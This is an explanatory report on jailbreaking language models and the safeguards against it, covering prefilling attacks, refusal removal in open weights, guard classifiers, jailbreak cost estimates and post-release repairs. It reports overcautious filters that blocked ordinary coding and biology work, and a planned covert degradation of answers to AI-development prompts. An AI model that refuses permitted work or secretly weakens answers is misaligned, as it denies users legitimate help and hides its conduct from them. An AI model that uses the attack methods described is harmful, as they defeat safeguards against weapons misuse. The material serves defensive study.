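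FAR.AI's broader study from February 2026 suggests that Kimi is typical. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote five variants of each of 23 kinds of opening, for 115 tries per request. They also sent every request 115 times without an opening, so that both conditions had the same number of tries, a control that many jailbreak studies lack. An answer counted as a success only if two guard classifiers, neither of which saw the opening, both judged it strongly harmful.

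With all the openings available, the attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. Among the large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, at 75%. The most effective kind of opening, used alone, reached 74% on GLM-4.7 and more than 90% on several others. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Some models often gave harmful answers even without these openings. When the researchers repeated each request, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of them.

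Some attacks also take less effort than prefilling. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused all their direct requests (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate | Attacker's preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public, written for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Invented claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
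| Opening of the answer supplied | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some single characters had made older models produce gibberish instead of refusals. The public jailbreak required only access to the user's message.

The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have put guard classifiers around the model or turned off prefilling. Any outer safeguards it had did not stop the attacks. The results are therefore evidence about how one company ran its service as well as about open weights. DeepSeek could have fixed the service, but not the copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

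### Why outer safeguards stay behind

Guard classifiers run outside the model, so someone who downloads its parameters does not get them. If the developer also publishes a guard classifier, the person can run the model equally well without it. They can also leave out software that monitors activations, and they can ignore a rule against prefilling because they control the text that goes into the model. The developer also cannot stop misuse by closing an account, since running the model does not require one.

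Refusal training comes with the parameters, but a person who holds them can edit it out, for example by removing the refusal direction. People who do this share the resulting "abliterated" models, so an attacker does not need the skill to make one. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, treats these copies as a distinct problem in terrorist misuse of AI.

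Size is a partial obstacle to running a released model without safeguards. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than any ordinary home computer has. Many people will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can add filters and keep records. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent machines and install the model themselves.

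Publishing a model's parameters has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says these include private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, for example, has good reason to run a model on its own machines. These benefits have to be weighed against the loss of outer safeguards.

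### Taking the knowledge out

A developer that cannot enforce outer safeguards can try to make the model itself less capable of harm. Moonshot did this for hacking, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

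Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it made the program run arbitrary code within three attempts.

| Model | Exploitation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
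| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports these figures, which come from Moonshot's own test. Removing labelled security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed on that test, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain it would have made without the removal. Skill at ordinary programming probably carries over to writing exploits, which would limit how much removing such material can achieve.

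Removing a skill from a model is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a supplied opening can bypass a refusal but cannot provide a skill the model lacks. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could still try to train the skill back in. Moonshot's test also covers only one kind of harm, so it does not show whether removal would work for chemistry or biology.

Moonshot argues that an open release should not extend what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. It does not claim to have made the model harmless. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. DeepSeek's higher score lends a little support to the point about attackers, since a hacker who wanted an open model already had a slightly better one.

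In a later outside check, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither finished the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026 only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. About five months later, anyone could download a model that performed comparably on these tests.

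That delay matches AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The earlier Kimi K3 was much weaker than its successor. In an evaluation by US and UK government testers, published by NIST, the US standards institute, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, but because K3 was less capable, this weakness mattered less than it would in the later model.

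### What hosted services add

The operator of a hosted service can place safeguards at every stage between the user's first message and the finished answer, and can also act afterwards. Each layer guards against a different kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it should catch | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| No prefilling | A programmer writes a compliant opening | A prompt that leads the model to write that opening itself |
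| Refusal training | A plainly harmful request | Rewording, translation or a changed opening |
| Guard classifier on the request | A harmful request that the model would answer | Indirect wording, or a request spread over several messages |
| Guard classifier on the answer | A harmless-looking request that draws a harmful answer | Harmful text in disguise |
| Classifier on activations | Harm that the model represents but does not act on | Requests whose harm the model represents only weakly |
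| Review of stored conversations | A pattern across many requests or accounts | A single success, which reviewers find too late |
| Identity checks and bans | Repeated attempts by one person | New or stolen accounts |
| Repair after release | A jailbreak that has become known | A jailbreak that nobody has reported |

Developers have largely closed the simplest route, prefilling. Anthropic has withdrawn it from its newer models, and Kien Do, a software developer at the security company TrendAI, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a customer that the company had "no plans to allow pre-fill", although it is useful for programmers. A ban on prefilling is easy to enforce and leaves no room for misjudging a request, because the software only has to check whether the last turn belongs to the assistant. The ban does not stop attacks that work through the user's message.

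OpenAI uses most of the other layers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it says it combines trained refusals, guard classifiers around the model, later detection of abuse in stored records, and action against the people responsible. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that check the model's activations for cyber abuse. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled difficult requests, drawn from real use and from human attackers, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that better refusal training can reduce both types of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

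Operators of image generators have reason to check both input and output, because a harmless description can produce a forbidden picture that only an output check can catch. OpenAI says that a monitor in ChatGPT's image tool examines all the text and pictures that go in, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

Anthropic varies the safeguards by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The decision to help therefore depends partly on the user's identity, which can be checked during an application. A classifier often can't tell a security team from a criminal from one prompt, since both may ask how a flaw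 works.

When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June 2026, it began sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The safety of this arrangement depends on the weaker model, because an attacker can keep talking to it.

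### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what guard classifiers add to a large commercial model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. They used a language model to generate training examples of both kinds from the list, and varied the examples' language and style. One classifier then checked requests, and a second scored the answer as the model wrote it, so that the software could stop the answer partway through. Including allowed content in the rules serves the same purpose as the balanced wordings in Karne's retraining experiments.

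The researchers first offered rewards to people who could break a prototype. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result did not show that a usable system could be equally strong.

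The improved classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and answering took 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. After about 3,700 hours of combined effort, four people got past all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The low success rate on prepared prompts did not predict how a large group of motivated people would do.

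In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed the computing demands and one of the weaknesses. An answer can look harmless on its own when its meaning depends on the question, so they trained a classifier to judge the two together. To avoid running it on every exchange, they added a lighter check that sends it only suspicious exchanges. They also added small probes that read activations the model has already computed. The combination used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 500 in every million requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability.

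AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. That much expert work is a serious obstacle for a casual user but only a small one for a well-funded group. AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

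These tests focused on a few subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. A classifier trained for those subjects does not protect against fraud or harassment, and a strong published result for one subject does not show that the developer's whole service is equally hard to break.

### The price of a jailbreak

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between companies that use different testers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested four hosted models with the same attacks and reported the result as a price. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a method as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology.

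| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

A simplified model shows what such a price contains. If testing one candidate method costs c, and a fraction q of the candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tries them at random pays

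c / q

on average before finding one. The price therefore depends on the attacker's collection of candidates as well as on the model. FAR.AI found that people with real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, which would cut the price for those people accordingly. The researchers also held some attacks back, and they describe a good result as resistance to the methods they tried.

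FAR.AI credits the two strong results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. That is plausible, since the developers of both models describe several layers. But the four models differ in their training and in many other ways, and nobody removed one layer at a time to see which mattered. The comparison shows that a hosted model can be more than 200 times as expensive to break as a competitor, but not how much of that difference comes from refusal training and how much from the software around the model.

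The price also matters less if the attacker pays it once and then uses the method many times. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,000. Someone who makes 10,000 harmful requests with it pays $1.40 for each. If the operator notices after ten requests and blocks the method, each has cost $1,400. Monitoring and repair can therefore add protection even when they don't stop the first successful attack. With downloaded weights, the method keeps working indefinitely, and the price per request falls towards the cost of running the model.

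An attacker can also give up on a well-defended model and try a less protected one. FAR.AI therefore argues for a minimum standard for all leading models, built only from defences that some developers already use. Strong safeguards on a single model are still useful when the alternatives are less capable. During the months when the best closed models are ahead, their safeguards block access to capabilities that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. AISI values the same period because it gives defenders advance notice.

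### Repairs and disputed jailbreaks

Developers can repair safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Soon after the model launched on 9 June 2026, a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July, Anthropic had made the model available again with a new guard classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases".

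About three weeks is quick compared with DeepSeek, whose new model was vulnerable to a jailbreak already circulating for the previous one. But the 99% figure applies to a known technique, and an adaptive attack may do much better, as it did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed one vulnerability, but only weak evidence of how long an attacker would need to find another.

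People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. After the release of Fable 5, a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including explosives, and said they came from a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. An answer that breaks a refusal rule may not meet that standard if it contains only information available in a library.

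A scale of severity could make such disputes easier to settle. In its July announcement, Anthropic published an early draft of one and a list of the harms that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not prevent. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and scores a jailbreak on four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. The scale resembles the graded scoring of Souly and colleagues, but it rates a whole method instead of a single answer. Because the draft comes from the developer whose product is under attack, outside researchers would need to be able to apply the scale themselves.

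Public jailbreak reports are a poor basis for estimating how often safeguards fail. People post their successes but rarely their failed attempts. Skilled attackers with criminal aims have a reason to keep working methods secret, so the published methods may also be less dangerous. Evidence of misuse that investigators recover is also biased because it comes from people careless enough to leave it behind. Both sources can show that a weakness exists and what methods people use, but measuring a failure rate requires a fixed set of requests and a count of every attempt.

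### What the safeguards cost their users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not a false refusal rate, because it includes correct detections, a session can contain many requests, and the user normally still got an answer from the weaker model.

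An average over all sessions also hides which users the classifiers affect most. Most people never ask about software flaws or viruses, while a security engineer or a biologist may do so all day. SecurityBrief UK lists debugging, patching, incident response and the study of malware among the activities that Anthropic considers harmless, but the classifiers could still block such work when they could not clearly identify it as safe. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, says the filters seem "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

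Developers can adjust safeguards after release so that they interfere less with harmless requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company expected everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results, to benefit most. A reduction this large suggests that most of the earlier switches were unnecessary, but the figure alone does not show whether the looser safeguards also let more harmful requests through.

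Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. In the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because its cyber safeguards reacted to ordinary programming tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Tests made only of harmless questions with alarming words would miss this kind of error.

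The same blog reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack succeeded against the weaker model that the safeguards had switched the conversation to. The switch may still have reduced the danger, because a less capable model can give less help. But an operator that tests only the main model will miss such attacks.

Some safeguards are hard for users to notice. The first system card for Fable 5 described a plan to degrade answers subtly when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes an immediate outcry, in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Anthropic revised the passage within two days, according to its *System Card* (2026). Users who do not know that an answer has been degraded may rely on it, whereas after a visible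 refusal they can rephrase the question, complain or go to another company. Outside researchers who count refusals would also miss the degraded answers.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. An operator that wants to find patterns across weeks of requests has to store conversations and link them to accounts, and people may have to read some of them. Identity checks require users to give up anonymity before they have done anything wrong. A lawyer or doctor who handles confidential material may have to avoid a service because of the records that make it safer. Filters that assess each exchange and then discard it avoid much of this, but they cannot detect someone who spreads a harmful project over fifty innocent-looking requests.

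Strong test results can also lead an operator to trust a system too much. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning appears in a section on whether the model behaves as intended, but it also applies to jailbreak tests. A company that puts a hosted model into its own product, with new instructions and connections to other software, is running a system that the developer's testers never attacked.
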